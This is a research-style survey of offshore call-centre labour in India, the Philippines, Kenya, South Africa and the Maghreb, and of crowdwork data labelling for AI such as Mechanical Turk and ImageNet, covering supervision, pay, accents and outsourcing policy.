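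Datta found that a score could have up to 30 components, many of them judgements about manners. The client and the supplier's own analyst each marked six calls per agent every month. Human listeners could cover only such samples, a limit that AI monitoring would later remove. A low mark could still have serious consequences. One worker who needed 90 percent hit a letter key instead of "enter", changed a customer's name, and was put in what the centre called the "bucket". Getting out required two months in a row above 90 percent, which took the worker four months to achieve.

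The scoring gave the client some influence over individual agents it had never met. It also let the client set targets for qualities that are hard to specify. For example, a client could require an average politeness score of 90, though the score may not have measured politeness well. In the terms of Gereffi and colleagues, such targets codify part of a job that would otherwise need a closer relationship between the two companies.

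### The client's people and the supplier's

Whether client staff were present depended on who owned the centre. Nearly all the multinationals that were new to India sent some managers from home to run their subsidiaries, despite the expense. In the documented cases, clients supervised outside suppliers mostly from a distance, through live listening, scores and reports. Clients also set rules for the room where agents worked. Guards searched agents at the door, and nobody could bring in a telephone, a handbag or a sheet of paper, because customers were reading out their financial details.

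Companies that subcontract call-centre work still take part in its daily management. *Service work and subcontracting in the new economy* (Alvarez-Galvan, 2010) draws on interviews with 65 workers and managers at call-centre subcontractors in Mexico City and treats their workplaces as having more than one employer. It links narrow jobs and the style of supervision to the difficulty of coordinating with client companies.

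A client that can demand an agent's removal has much of an employer's power without an employer's duties. In the dismissals that agents described to D'Cruz and Noronha, the client's influence was less direct, and it did not need to know who was being dismissed. The agents' own managers dismissed people for poor results, sick leave without permission or rudeness to a customer, and gave the client's contract as the reason. One agent who was too ill to come in received a call on his mobile telling him not to return.

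Clients could more easily remove all the agents on an account at once. Philippine contracts allowed "termination for convenience", which let a client end the account even if the supplier was not at fault. Agents who lost their account could end up "floating" while they waited for another, and one small firm suspended their contracts during the wait.

### Accents and borrowed names

Indian agents had usually studied English for about 15 years, but employers did not consider this enough. NASSCOM reported one job offer for every four applicants across business process outsourcing. Taylor and Bain found that the rate for call centres was closer to one in 12 or even one in 20, mostly because of accents. In a survey, 28 percent of Indian centres had difficulty recruiting.

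New recruits first had to "neutralise" their accents. Taylor and Bain watched a trainer from Canada lead them through tongue-twisters to correct their "v" and "r" sounds. Some centres then expected agents to pick up the customer's accent. One British company sent retired schoolteachers to India to explain British politics and difficult place names.

Clients wrote many of these requirements into the service-level agreement. Agents took Western names and hid where they were, a practice Mirchandani calls locational masking. If a customer asked, they named the country where the client was based. If pressed, they cited security or said they were in Asia. According to D'Cruz and Noronha, clients wanted customers to feel that nothing had changed since the work left the country. Many agents accepted the masking because it protected them from racist abuse, but they also worried that a question about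 the local weather could expose them. A Mumbai manager thought false accents were pointless because customers could "see through" them.

Data entry operators in Barbados had worked under keystroke counts and accuracy guarantees, but no client cared how they spoke. In voice work, the requirements also covered workers' manner and the names they used.

### Selling by telephone

In outbound work, the agent rings the customer, usually to sell something or collect a debt. A predictive dialler rings several numbers from a list at once and connects the agent only when someone answers. This removes the wait between calls, which had also given agents a rest.

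Inbound agents had to take as many calls as possible, while outbound agents had to complete a set number of units, such as sales. A conversion target is the share of conversations that should end in a sale. Suppose an agent speaks to 100 people in a shift and the client pays the supplier $20 a sale. At a conversion rate of 2 percent, the shift brings in $40. At 1 percent it brings in $20, which only covers the cost of the agent in the earlier example. Because the client pays nothing for refusals, the supplier bears the risk of low sales. It passes some of that risk on to its agents if it pays them partly by commission.

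Kleibert visited a Philippine company with about 100 workers that made only cold calls and earned its income from sales. It found clients through an online broker, some of whom did not pay or turned out to be running scams. The company was struggling to avoid bankruptcy. When agents underperformed, it suspended their contracts until a new project came in. Work on larger sales could be steadier. Another Philippine supplier sold businesses server equipment worth thousands of dollars, though only small teams did this.

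Outbound selling often came first because it was easy to move. Dossani and Kenney heard that a company could transfer an outbound centre to India within a month, while a complex back-office operation might take a year. A vice president of the Philippine industry association recalled that outbound calls came first there too, followed by basic customer service and technical support. Outbound selling also carried less risk for the client than customer service, where a badly handled complaint could lose it a customer.

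### The limits of moving voice work

Taylor and Bain see Indian call centres as an extreme version of mass production. Companies broke up their telephone work, kept the difficult or risky calls, and sent the simplest to India. Taylor and Bain call this a form of exported Taylorism, after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who divided factory jobs into small timed tasks. British executives had praised Indian graduates as more committed workers who would make a career of answering telephones, but Taylor and Bain dispute the idea that India had solved the problems of call-centre management.

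They argue that a call centre has conflicting aims. It exists to cut costs, which favours short scripted calls, but it also has to satisfy customers, which requires agents who can converse. Distance makes both aims harder to achieve. In their survey of British companies that had moved work abroad, the most common problem was language and cultural misunderstanding, followed by the difficulty of managing from a distance. Companies responded to the second problem with stricter targets, which made the job harder for agents to bear.

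Turnover was high, with agents in Datta's study staying with an employer for eight months on average. Most worked at night to match American or British office hours, and some also spent up to four hours travelling. Srivastava and Theodore had found consultants' reports advertising some offshore locations for their low turnover, but they warn that such reports were written to promote offshoring. High turnover is especially costly when employers need 12 or more applicants to find one suitable agent.

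Some companies changed their minds about offshoring. Stanford FSI's *Rafiq Dossani comments on U.S. business process outsourcing* reproduces a press report that Dell had shifted some computer support away from India and that General Electric had moved its appliance calls back to the Phoenix area. Dossani and Kenney were more positive about quality, judging by the title of their report "Went for Cost, Stayed for Quality", which Stanford APARC's *Interview with Rafiq Dossani in Silicon Valley Biz Ink* describes. Both accounts could be right, since Dossani and Kenney studied back-office processing as well as calls, and back-office workers such as accountants do not need to sound American.

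Taylor and Bain did their fieldwork in 2003 and expected more complex calls to be offshored in time. Later work by Taylor, cited by Noronha and D'Cruz, found that companies still commonly sent their mass-market calls to India and served premium customers at home. By 2006–07 the industry, including back offices, had grown to 553,000 direct employees, so offshoring was limited more in the kind of work than in the amount.

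### Bullying without a bully

D'Cruz and Noronha use the term "depersonalised bullying" for "the routine subjugation, both covert and overt, of employees" through the way an organisation works. Ordinary workplace bullying targets a particular person, but call-centre managers shouted at everyone who fell behind, and agents did not take it personally. The agents attributed the pressure to the service-level agreement, believing that if the supplier failed to meet it, the client would go elsewhere and everyone would lose their jobs.

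The agents worked for subsidiaries or outside suppliers and earned an average of about 12,900 rupees a month. Many described their work as oppressive but still defended it. The pay was better than they could get elsewhere, and employers encouraged them to think of themselves as professionals, who put up with strain and do not join unions. Resistance was small and individual. Some agents muted the line and cursed, while others pressed a button that sent them to the back of the queue for calls, or entered a wrong email address after a bad call so the customer could not receive a feedback form.

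The sample is limited because only one company allowed the researchers to approach its employees, so they found most of the other participants through personal contacts. More importantly, the agents' explanation was convenient for their bosses. A contract may require five-minute calls without requiring managers to scream. When agents said that superiors had "no choice", they were repeating the reasoning employers used against unions, that any disruption would send the work abroad. D'Cruz and Noronha recognise this and describe the agents as taking part in their own oppression. The contract explains why every centre had this kind of pressure, but it explains less well why managers responded with humiliation instead of hiring more people, which would have been cheap at $1.50 an hour.

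The state also helped employers. Several Indian state governments exempted the industry from a 1946 law that requires larger employers to set out their rules on discipline and dismissal. India's central labour office advised its inspectors that routine visits might be unnecessary because these employees were educated enough to protect themselves. Noronha and D'Cruz point out that most labour law still applied, whatever employers said. Almost all the British companies that moved calls to India recognised unions at home, but none did so in India. Dismissed workers, unlike those who resigned, got no release letter, and finding another job without one was almost impossible. A Delhi agent who lost his job after organising a protest against forced overtime set up an email group for unhappy colleagues, which had 310 members by the end of 2004.

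### Why the Philippines

In 2003, Dossani and Kenney considered the Philippines the only strong competitor to India, but thought it had too few workers and a reputation for political instability. Within about ten years, Indian companies were opening call centres in the Philippines.

Colonial history is one explanation for the Philippine call-centre industry's bond with the United States, which ruled the country from 1898 to 1946. Jan Padios uses the phrase "colonial recall" to explain this bond in *A Nation on the Line* (2018). American officials made English the language of schooling, and call centres draw on that English and on a familiarity with American speech and manners that the industry advertises to clients. French companies used a similar colonial tie in North Africa.

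An official at the Philippine Board of Investments told Kleibert about an American client that would give its account to an Indian supplier only if Filipinos took the calls. The official estimated that 15 of the 20 largest Indian outsourcing companies had opened Philippine offices, mainly because clients asked for them. An investment official has reason to flatter the country, but Indian companies did open offices there and used them mostly for voice work.

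Cost explains why the calls left the United States, but not why clients would choose the Philippines over India. In 2012, annual revenue per employee was about $17,500 at Philippine voice companies and about $18,200 across Indian business process outsourcing as a whole. These figures are only a rough proxy for price and cover slightly different kinds of work, but a 4 percent gap seems too small to have caused the industry to relocate.

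Policy does not clearly distinguish the two countries either. The Philippines liberalised its economy from the 1980s and offered incentives to foreign investors in special economic zones. India opened technology parks with tax exemptions and data links in 1990, and its states competed by offering further concessions. Policy and cheaper lines do help explain when the industry grew. The colonial explanation is weaker on this point, since American rule ended in 1946 and the Philippine call-centre industry took off only after 2000. The Philippines had also led the world in remote data entry in the early 1990s, and that work did not depend on workers' accents.

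English came to India through British rule, yet Taylor and Bain found that no more than 20,000 of India's 75,000 or more agents served Britain in 2003. A former colony did not have to sell mainly to its former ruler. "Colonial recall" is therefore most convincing as an explanation of which low-cost country got the American voice calls once cost and technology had made it possible to move them. The explanation would be stronger with evidence that customers were more satisfied with Filipino agents, since clients may have acted on a stereotype.

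### Whether the Philippines moved up

Kleibert conducted 46 interviews in the Philippines and 21 in India between 2011 and 2013 to find out whether the Philippines was following India into better-paid work. Kleibert examined skill and revenue separately.

The work did become more skilled. In a survey of 111 companies, the number handling specialist financial work rose from 4 in 2008 to 25 in 2013, while the number running contact centres rose from 42 to 76. Specialist financial work grew faster, but from a very small base. Only 18 percent of the companies that received the survey answered it.

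Between 2008 and 2012, revenue per employee in business process outsourcing rose by 17 percent in India but stayed the same in the Philippines. Back-office work in the Philippines brought in less per employee than answering telephones, about $16,000 against $17,500. Kleibert suggests that this was because big call centres benefited from economies of scale and had been running longer. The figures may also understate what some back offices were worth, because a subsidiary's revenue can depend on what its parent company decides to pay it.

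Subsidiaries took on the most skilled work. An international law firm opened a small Philippine office in 2007 for billing and accounts, and later had it research conflicts of interest and check the backgrounds of lawyers the firm planned to hire. The firm could send these confidential tasks to the Philippines because it owned the office. This contradicts the usual expectation that a parent company's tight control holds a subsidiary back. However, decisions were still made outside the Philippines, and the savings could also stay outside the country.

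Outside suppliers mostly became more efficient at what they already did. One cut its support calls with a video showing customers how to change a printer cartridge, but its research staff in India and the United States had developed the idea. A manager at another said it still looked for the same communication and computer skills in applicants. Filipino-owned companies did worst. A former director of the industry association recalled that of about 50 Filipino-owned contact centres, perhaps five grew large, and American or Indian companies eventually bought them.

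Before call centres arrived, India already had large software companies of its own, with foreign clients and experienced managers, and these companies added telephone work to their services. The often-quoted gap in revenue per employee across all offshore services, $31,700 in India against $16,800 in the Philippines, mostly reflects this software business. In outsourced office and telephone work alone, the two countries' figures were close. India's advantage was that its companies could drop simple calls. One told Kleibert it would now take on customer service only as part of a larger contract, because margins on calls alone were too low. The Philippine association's vice president wanted to encourage local companies too, but admitted that this was "not in the forefront of our strategy".

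## Outsourcing spreads to Africa, 2000 to 2015

Kenya openly copied the outsourcing industries of India and the Philippines. Its suppliers formed a trade association in 2007, modelled on the Indian and Philippine ones, and officials visited both countries to work out what Kenya could offer that neither of them could. For *The Domestic Turn* (2015), Mann and Graham drew on 49 interviews with managers and policy-makers, carried out in 2012 and 2013. They set out to study exports, but found that many of the companies had turned to Kenyan clients.

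### A national plan for answering telephones

A small trade had already started without government involvement. Internet cafés did piecework from online marketplaces after closing time. A two-person company that began doing online research for foreigners in 2002 had 17 staff by 2006. In 2005 Nik Nesbitt, a Kenyan businessman who had been working overseas, founded a call centre called KenCall. Several rivals followed, each with 100 to 500 workers. Before 2009 almost all their clients were abroad.

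In 2007 Kenya's development plan, Vision 2030, named outsourcing as one of six pillars of economic growth. It called for a business park with 7,500 desks, training programmes, incentives and an aggressive marketing campaign. Mann and Graham give the plan's target as 20,000 direct jobs, while *Workplace selves, interactive service work and outsourcing* (Free, 2015), a doctoral thesis on Nairobi's call centres, gives it as 7,500 by the end of 2012. Both targets were small compared with the half a million people already working in India's outsourcing industry.

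A new agency, the Kenya ICT Board, toured trade fairs from 2008 and commissioned a report from the consultancy McKinsey, which thought Kenya could compete in call-centre work because it had many graduates with "neutral" English accents. An official told Free that clients at the fairs had complained about Indian accents. Investors hoped to win perhaps 2 percent of the international voice market. According to a former team leader, the thinking was that answering calls would be easy.

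### Four cables and a subsidy

The internet connection seemed to be the main obstacle. East Africa had no undersea fibre-optic cable until 2009, so Kenyan companies relied on satellites and paid as much as $1,700 a month for bandwidth that cost Indian and Filipino companies $250. Satellite links also delayed speech on calls. A former manager told Free that some clients had systems that could detect a poor line.

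Four cables then reached Kenya in about three years. SEACOM, financed mostly by South African investors, came first in 2009. By 2010 Kenya also had TEAMS, a partnership between the government, local internet providers and the Emirati company Etisalat, and EASSy, partly funded by development banks. LION2 followed in 2012. While companies waited for the cables, the government subsidised their bandwidth with about $920,000 from a World Bank programme for putting public services online.

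The subsidy attracted companies that probably should not have entered the industry. Paul Kukubo, the ICT Board's chief executive, said in 2009 that many applicants were new businesses whose real problem was "a basic lack of capacity and understanding of the industry itself". When such companies failed, foreign clients thought less of Kenya, which hurt the established suppliers too.

Free cites an estimate that the cost of bandwidth fell from about 6,000 shillings per megabyte in 2007 to 500 in 2010. Mann and Graham report that prices fell less than companies had hoped, which may also be true. But if the connection had been the main obstacle, a fall of more than 90 percent should have brought in a lot of foreign work.

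### The work that arrived

Mann, Graham and Friederici (2014) found that Rwanda had no active outsourcing industry and that Kenya's had fallen far short of expectations. In *The Internet and Business Process Outsourcing in East Africa*, they compared the hopes expressed in 378 East African media sources with what they heard in 102 interviews in Kenya and Rwanda. They found so little outsourcing that they widened the study to include software start-ups and electronic payment companies.

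Some of this was bad timing. The financial crisis began before the cables were ready, and Barack Obama campaigned in 2008 against companies that sent American jobs abroad. Many Kenyan managers blamed his speeches for their losses. Mann and Graham suggest that such talk harms a newcomer more than an established destination. An American company could keep sending work to India without mentioning it, but Kenya needed clients who would recommend it in public.

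Size was a more lasting problem. One manager ran a centre with eight agents by day and four at night, while larger Nairobi companies told him they had 100 on each shift. A colleague who visited India had seen "warehouses full of thousands". Clients wanted to know whether a supplier could grow and would survive. A small company needed more agents to win a big contract, but could not keep them without that contract.

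Kenyan companies also lacked people in the United States and Britain who could sell for them. Mann and colleagues found that business relationships rarely began online, and that clients wanted to meet and trust a supplier first. Many Kenyan companies therefore took work second-hand from Indian ones. Some managers believed they got this work because Kenyan accents suited it, while others suspected the Indian companies were keeping the better contracts. Free's evidence supports that suspicion, at least for remote sales. Indian companies kept the more promising names and passed on lists of potential customers that were several weeks old. One small centre that Free observed depended on two contracts from an intermediary, one for administering loans to British customers and the other for selling "male enhancement pills" to Americans and Canadians.

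Much of the second-hand work paid only for results, such as completed sales, and newcomers often discovered after signing that they could not make money on the terms. Some clients also refused to pay over small errors.

### Working for Kenyans

By 2013, companies that had once worked almost entirely for foreign clients estimated that 20 to 40 percent of their clients were foreign. The main exceptions were impact-sourcing companies, which promise clients that their work will employ disadvantaged people. Some older suppliers also came to depend on Samasource, an impact-sourcing intermediary, for foreign work. Bitange Ndemo, who had been the senior civil servant responsible for the policy, said it had become "pointless to continue marketing Kenya abroad" while there was enough work at home.

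The government's interest also shifted, and the planned outsourcing park became Konza, a proposed technology city outside Nairobi meant to attract multinationals. Larsen, Mkalama and Mol (2023), in *Outsourcing in Africa*, report that nothing was built there for several years after 2013 and companies had still not moved in by early 2022. They put the whole industry at roughly 12,000 workers and blame its slow growth partly on the government's intermittent attention.

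Mann and Graham call the cables' effect "two-way globalisation". Better connections let Kenyan companies reach foreign clients, but they also made it easier for foreign service companies to enter Kenya and for Kenyan businesses to adopt foreign practices. Kenyan suppliers also sent some of their own work abroad, because foreign subcontractors could do large or complicated projects more cheaply.

The telephone company Airtel, for example, transferred its customer-service staff to Spanco Raps, an Indian-owned supplier. In 2012 the workers walked out over a pay cut to 15,000 shillings a month, about $175. Free describes another transfer, to the Nairobi supplier Horizon, in which pay reportedly fell from 36,000 shillings to 17,000. Kenya had hoped to export telephone services, but companies there used outsourcing to lower pay for existing ones.

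The cables were not the only cause of this, because Airtel's customers were in Kenya and their calls did not need an undersea link. Mann and Graham also cite a 2005 study that found formal companies in Nairobi already relied heavily on workers with informal contracts. Better connections probably strengthened this existing practice, and the arrival of outsourcing companies gave Kenyan employers a respectable way to extend it to office staff.

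Almost all the Kenyan managers wanted Indian competitors to come. They expected a well-known company to make Kenya look safe to clients, some of whom might then choose a local supplier. One manager suggested attracting a multinational with a contract from a state-owned company. But Kenya had many rivals for such investors. Another manager estimated that about 70 countries had included outsourcing in their national plans, and that incoming companies often asked for about £10,000 per worker.

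### In-house and outsourced agents in Nairobi

Free's thesis compares agents who worked directly for banks, telephone companies and an energy provider with agents who worked for outsourcing suppliers. Free interviewed 60 people between September 2012 and June 2013, including 22 agents and 10 team leaders. Free also spent time on eight call-centre floors, five belonging to suppliers and three to companies running their own centres, and collected questionnaires from 181 agents at eight companies.

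In-house managers tended to treat agents as low-status staff who should follow instructions. Suppliers gave agents more say in parts of their work and a friendlier atmosphere, an approach Free calls "strategic egalitarianism". Outsourced agents described their jobs as hard and insecure but tended to speak about them more favourably than in-house agents did.

Kenyan call floors sound friendlier than the ones Indian agents had described, although Kenyan suppliers also had client targets to meet. Pay problems may explain the friendliness. Several suppliers paid their agents late or not in full, and some agents said the job felt like an unpaid pastime. A pleasant workplace gave them a reason to wait for their wages.

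The comparison has a weakness, because small suppliers were among the most willing to let Free in, and companies with poor working conditions had good reason to refuse. Senior contacts at the companies also handed out the questionnaires, which may have made some agents cautious in their answers.

The evidence on pay and security is stronger because it does not depend on how agents felt about their managers. Moving a job from a client to a supplier could halve the wage. Clients sometimes kept complicated queries in-house and outsourced only routine calls, so outsourced agents also lost a route to promotion. When Free asked about unpaid wages, a member of a government working group on the industry said the problem would probably "resolve itself".

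### South Africa's larger industry

South Africa built the large contact centre industry that Kenya had wanted, but it mostly served South Africans. Anwar and Graham (2019), in *Does economic upgrading lead to social upgrading in contact centers?*, cite growth from an estimated 185 contact centres in 1997 to well over a thousand by 2012. In 2017 the industry employed about 229,000 people, but only 38,600 of them, or 17 percent, served customers abroad. Kenya's turn to domestic clients was therefore less unusual than it seemed to people who compared it with India.

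Britain supplied 67 percent of the foreign work, Australia 21.5 percent and the United States about 1 percent. Language, colonial history and similar office hours may all have contributed to Britain's share. South Africa also had good infrastructure, government incentives and a falling currency that made its workers cheaper for foreign companies. Large outsourcing companies, including Teleperformance, Webhelp and Genpact, opened centres there.

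Anwar and Graham ask whether workers benefit when their employers move into better-paid services. They call the companies' progress economic upgrading and the workers' progress social upgrading, which includes improvements in pay, hours and contracts, and in rights such as joining a union. A contact centre upgrades economically if it installs software that handles calls more efficiently, or adds technical support or data analysis to simple customer service.

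They conclude that economic upgrading can make workers either better or worse off. Their evidence comes from 34 interviews in Johannesburg in 2016, 16 of them with workers. These show that both outcomes happen, but not which is more common. Many managers refused access, citing confidentiality agreements with clients, so the researchers found some workers through social media and others beside the food stalls outside their offices. The Conversation's *Most call centre jobs are a dead end for South Africa's youth* suggests why a company's success might not benefit its staff. Labour agencies supply many agents on temporary or part-time terms, with little chance of promotion, and more advanced services create fewer openings for people without qualifications.

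### French voices from North Africa

French companies looked to the Maghreb, in north-western Africa, for the same reasons that American ones looked to India. It had many young graduates who had studied in French and would work for much less than French employees. *Ubiquité et discrimination des voix en centres d'appel* (Cuisance, 2022) describes a large French insurer that opened call centres outside five French cities in the 1990s and another in an unnamed Maghreb country in the early 2000s. Cuisance was employed there as an anthropologist for almost three years, starting in 2010.

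More than a thousand North African agents took calls from French customers about burst pipes, fires and burglaries. The insurer owned the call centre and employed the agents directly, and they did much the same work as their French colleagues. But it paid them less, gave them longer days and less holiday, and monitored them more closely. French agents earned a fixed salary, while North African agents' pay depended partly on how managers scored recordings of their calls.

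Management assumed that any trained French speaker could replace any other, and the system sent each call to whichever suitable agent was free. Customer surveys still showed clearly more dissatisfaction with the North African centre. If the system distributed calls at random, customers' problems should have been similar in both places, so the gap must have come from the service or from how customers perceived it. Cuisance's evidence points largely to customers' perceptions. A director who asked for file numbers and precise examples of bad service had trouble getting any. Staff at headquarters repeated a story, which nobody could verify, about agents who did not know that *nid-de-poule* (literally "hen's nest") means a pothole and thought a hen had caused the accident.

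Customers and staff ranked agents' voices by where they came from. One French manager noted that people complained about the North African accent but never about accents from northern France, the south-west or the Paris suburbs. A customer in Paris had trouble saying what was wrong, but mentioned politeness that seemed excessive or put on. French agents who feared for their jobs had another reason to find fault. One said the work was leaving France and being done less well.

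The insurer's agents taught themselves to sound more French, whereas Indian call centres trained their staff to lose their accents. The insurer's agents asked callers for a postcode and looked up the town to avoid asking how to spell a name every French person knows. They learned to say *lavabo* only for a bathroom basin and *évier* for a kitchen sink. They copied the way customers pronounced certain words, checked the weather in France each day and mentioned Christmas. The company got these improvements without paying for a course or admitting that accents mattered.

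French clients could be more explicit in Senegal. In *Ethnographie des centres d'appels au Sénégal* (Tine, 2021), an agent in Dakar, the capital, says the golden rule was to be productive, have no accent and smile on the telephone. Supervisors there could listen to any call and see the agent's screen. Senegal had tried to attract the industry with 25-year tax exemptions, training courses and a single office for registering companies, much as Madagascar used its free zones. Yet two call centres accounted for 90 percent of the direct jobs the industry created, and in 2018 they employed only about 2,500 people in Dakar.

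### What was in place by 2015

These countries had built an industry for telephone calls, but a company that wanted images labelled could use much of it.

| In place by 2015 | Example | Likely use to a buyer of annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Call floors that Nairobi companies had fitted out for foreign contracts | High if the data is confidential or the work needs supervision |
| Bandwidth | Kenya's four undersea cables | High, for moving images and video |
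| Supervisors | Team leaders in charge of 10 to 50 agents, and analysts who graded calls | High |
| Graduates used to client metrics | Agents in all these countries | High, though their accents would not matter |
| Tax regimes | Senegal's 25-year exemptions | Some, but many rival countries offered the same |
| Trade associations | Kenya's outsourcing society | Low |
| Unused capacity | Kenyan suppliers short of foreign work | High at first, for a quick start at a low price |

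Supervisors were probably the hardest of these to replace. A quality analyst who had spent years marking samples of calls against a client's checklist could learn to mark samples of labelled images. A team leader already knew how to keep a shift on target for a client the team had never met. A new company could rent a building within weeks, but training people for these jobs would take longer.

Unused capacity is harder to assess because none of these studies measured it. Kenyan companies had clearly prepared for more foreign work than they received, and their domestic contracts paid badly. They therefore had good reason to accept annotation work at prices a busy call centre would have refused. Such low prices would help the buyer more than the supplier.

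Annotation would also remove some of the difficulties that had held these countries back. Customers would not hear the workers, so a North African accent would do no harm. A slow connection is also less of a problem for labelling than for telephone calls, because nobody is waiting on the line. But Kenya would lose its main selling point, spoken English, and would have to compete with countries whose workers could read instructions in English but not hold a conversation in it.

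Kenyan suppliers still needed someone to find them clients. Mann and Graham asked managers in a focus group to draw their companies' place in the value chain. The drawings showed how much the companies relied on intermediaries and how expensive it was to employ a salesperson in a rich country. Impact-sourcing organisations already had American offices, with staff who could meet clients and promise on-time delivery. A technology company in California could buy labels through such an office without knowing anything about Kenya's call centres.

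## Crowdwork platforms and countries without an outsourcing industry, 2005 to 2025

From late 2005, a company that wanted images labelled could also do without a supplier by posting small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website owned by the American retailer, and paying whoever completed them. Amazon named the site after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" that had a human player hidden inside, and advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence". According to Krystal Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), more than 500,000 people had signed up at one time. Kauffman did this work full-time after an illness and later became an organiser for the site's workers.

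### How a task reached a worker

Clients, which Amazon called requesters, wrote the instructions, set the price and decided how long a worker could hold a task. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, any qualified worker could accept the task, which started a timer. If the timer ran out, the site offered the task to someone else. Once the worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. The requester paid nothing for a rejected answer but still owned it. In a 2008 example reproduced in lecture slides from Georgia Tech, a worker earned one cent for answering yes or no to "Is this a dog?" about a picture.

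Requesters were supposed to have good cause for rejecting work, but Amazon did not settle disputes. A worker could only write to the requester and hope for a reply.

Software did much of the work that team leaders and quality analysts did in a call centre. Amazon's statistical models used approval rates, time on the site and variety of work to select "Masters", who could take tasks closed to other workers. Workers could not apply to become Masters. Amazon also capped the number of tasks a person could do each day, to catch people who used automated scripts. Kauffman reports that faulty algorithms suspended accounts and that requesters rejected finished work in bulk. Security checks could also ban members of the same household for sharing an internet address.

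Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* defined the site as only a "venue" and its workers as independent contractors, who had no sick leave, holiday pay or compensation for injuries. But Amazon ranked the workers, limited their daily output and forbade them to do the same tasks for a requester elsewhere, while requesters set the pay and judged the work. Amazon and the requesters together had most of an employer's powers without accepting an employer's duties.

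### Fourteen million images

ImageNet, the best-known dataset labelled through Mechanical Turk, is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) presented it in *ImageNet* as a resource for computer vision research. In 2012 it became the showcase for deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers that most AI now uses.

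The ImageNet team collected candidate pictures for each noun and needed people to check them. In a 2010 presentation, the team estimated that checking 10,000 candidates for each of 40,000 nouns, with three checks per picture, would require 1.2 billion checks. At two checks a second, one person would need 600 million seconds, which is 19 years without sleep or about 80 years at 40 hours a week. Between 100 and 1,000 people working at once, around the clock, would take from one to ten weeks.

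ImageNet had no images in July 2008, three million by that December and 11 million by April 2010, and it eventually reached 14 million. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the workforce as about 49,000 people in 167 countries. That is an average of fewer than 300 finished images per worker, but workers checked more than that on average because several people looked at each image and many candidate images were rejected.

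Workers saw a page of pictures and clicked on the ones that matched a given noun. Ambiguous nouns caused trouble. In WordNet, for example, "keyboard" can mean a rack of hooks for hanging keys. Some workers did not read the definitions, so the team added a quiz on them.

Because any one worker might be careless, several people voted on each picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a paper on the annual competition that used part of the collection, explains how the team set the number of votes. For every category, at least 10 people voted on each picture in an initial sample. The team used these votes to calculate how likely a picture was to belong in the category, given a pattern of answers. A specific category such as "Burmese cat" might need five votes per picture, more than the general category "cat".

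Suppose workers recognise a Burmese cat correctly 80 percent of the time. A majority vote among three workers will be right about 90 percent of the time, and among five about 94 percent. If workers recognise ordinary cats 95 percent of the time, a majority vote among three will be right more than 99 percent of the time. This assumes that workers make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful for a rare breed that most have never seen.

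Caribbean and Chinese data entry companies had keyed everything twice for the same reason. Nothing suggests that the ImageNet team learned the method from them, and buyers of cheap, unreliable work probably think of it on their own.

### Why researchers saw a break

Early studies found that Mechanical Turk had little in common with a call centre. Workers had no employer or office and earned money by the piece, and software assigned and policed the tasks. Amazon contrasted the site with hiring a large temporary workforce, which it called "time consuming, expensive, and difficult to scale". An Indian call-centre company had to pay for desks that stood idle during American nights, whereas Mechanical Turk workers bore the cost of idle time themselves because nobody paid them while they looked for the next task.

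Where the workers lived also made a comparison with offshoring less obvious. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study that found that 75 percent of Mechanical Turk's workers lived in the United States and 16 percent in India. Most of the work was therefore outsourced but not offshored, and American researchers naturally compared these workers with ride-hailing drivers. Payment rules may have kept some foreigners away. By 2026, workers abroad could be paid in Amazon gift cards, but only some could be paid into an American bank account.

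Some practices that looked new on crowdwork platforms were older. Data entry firms in Saint Lucia had paid by the keystroke, and clients had been setting targets for people they did not employ since the 1980s. But the Saint Lucian typists had an employer and social insurance. On Mechanical Turk, a client could buy one minute of a stranger's time and owe that person nothing afterwards.

The work then spread to poorer countries. This made the comparison with ride-hailing less convincing, because a platform can send an image to a cheaper worker abroad, while a ride needs a local driver. The International Labour Organization (ILO) found data workers in 75 countries in 2018. On the same international platforms, they earned an average of $4.70 an hour in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $1.33 in Africa. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial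 intelligence in Latin America*, attribute the gap partly to heavier competition in poorer countries. Clients also reserved some of the best-paid tasks for workers in particular places, most often North America.

### Fieldwork on three continents

*Where does AI come from?* is the most detailed comparison of platforms and companies. In it, Tubaro and colleagues, including Maxime Cornet, Clément Le Ludec and Juana Torres Cierpe, argue that AI data work continues earlier outsourcing. They began their research in France but soon found that French technology companies also bought data work from poorer French-speaking countries, so they extended the study to Madagascar. They added Spain and Latin America to cover another widely spoken language.

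| Setting | Fieldwork | Questionnaires | Interviews and visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2018–19 | 908, through one French platform | 92, with workers, technology companies and suppliers |
| Madagascar | 2020–22 | 294 | 215, including 180 workers, and visits to four data companies |
| Spain and Latin America | 2020–22 | 2,428, through two international platforms | 58 workers |

In Egypt, the team interviewed managers at three data companies in Cairo. Covid restrictions had forced them to cut back their plans there.

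The team warn that differences in how they gathered evidence "prevent cross-country comparisons strictly speaking", so they treat each country as a separate case and then set the cases side by side. The most important difference is that they reached Venezuelans through platforms and Malagasy workers mostly through companies, so the survey could easily have missed a Venezuelan annotation company. The contrast between the two countries is probably real, though it may be less sharp than it looks. The Madagascar study began online and still found few people working from home, and other researchers also report large numbers of Venezuelans on platforms. Casilli and colleagues and the Latin American article draw on much of the same fieldwork, so they do not confirm the contrast independently.

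The French results resemble early findings about Mechanical Turk. The platform accepted only French residents, and its clients were mostly French. Slightly over two-thirds of its workers had another job. Workers did the tasks from home, often without any contact with one another, and rarely full-time because the pay was too low and irregular. According to Casilli and colleagues, most were women, and more than one in five lived below the poverty line.

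### Venezuela after the currency collapse

Venezuela offers the best test of whether AI data work needs an existing outsourcing industry. Its economy depended on oil until the mid-2010s, and computing services made up only 0.02 percent of its exports between 2005 and 2010. Then falling oil prices, political conflict and sanctions caused a deep crisis, and the bolívar collapsed. Local wages could lose value from one day to the next, while platforms paid in dollars. Venezuelans began joining the platforms in large numbers around 2017 and eventually made up nearly 75 percent of the workforce on some of them.

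A person with a computer and an internet connection could register directly on a crowdwork platform, without needing a local company to hire them or a government to build a business park. Collecting the money was harder. Workers converted their dollars through online payment companies, individual brokers or the black market, and lost part of their earnings in fees.

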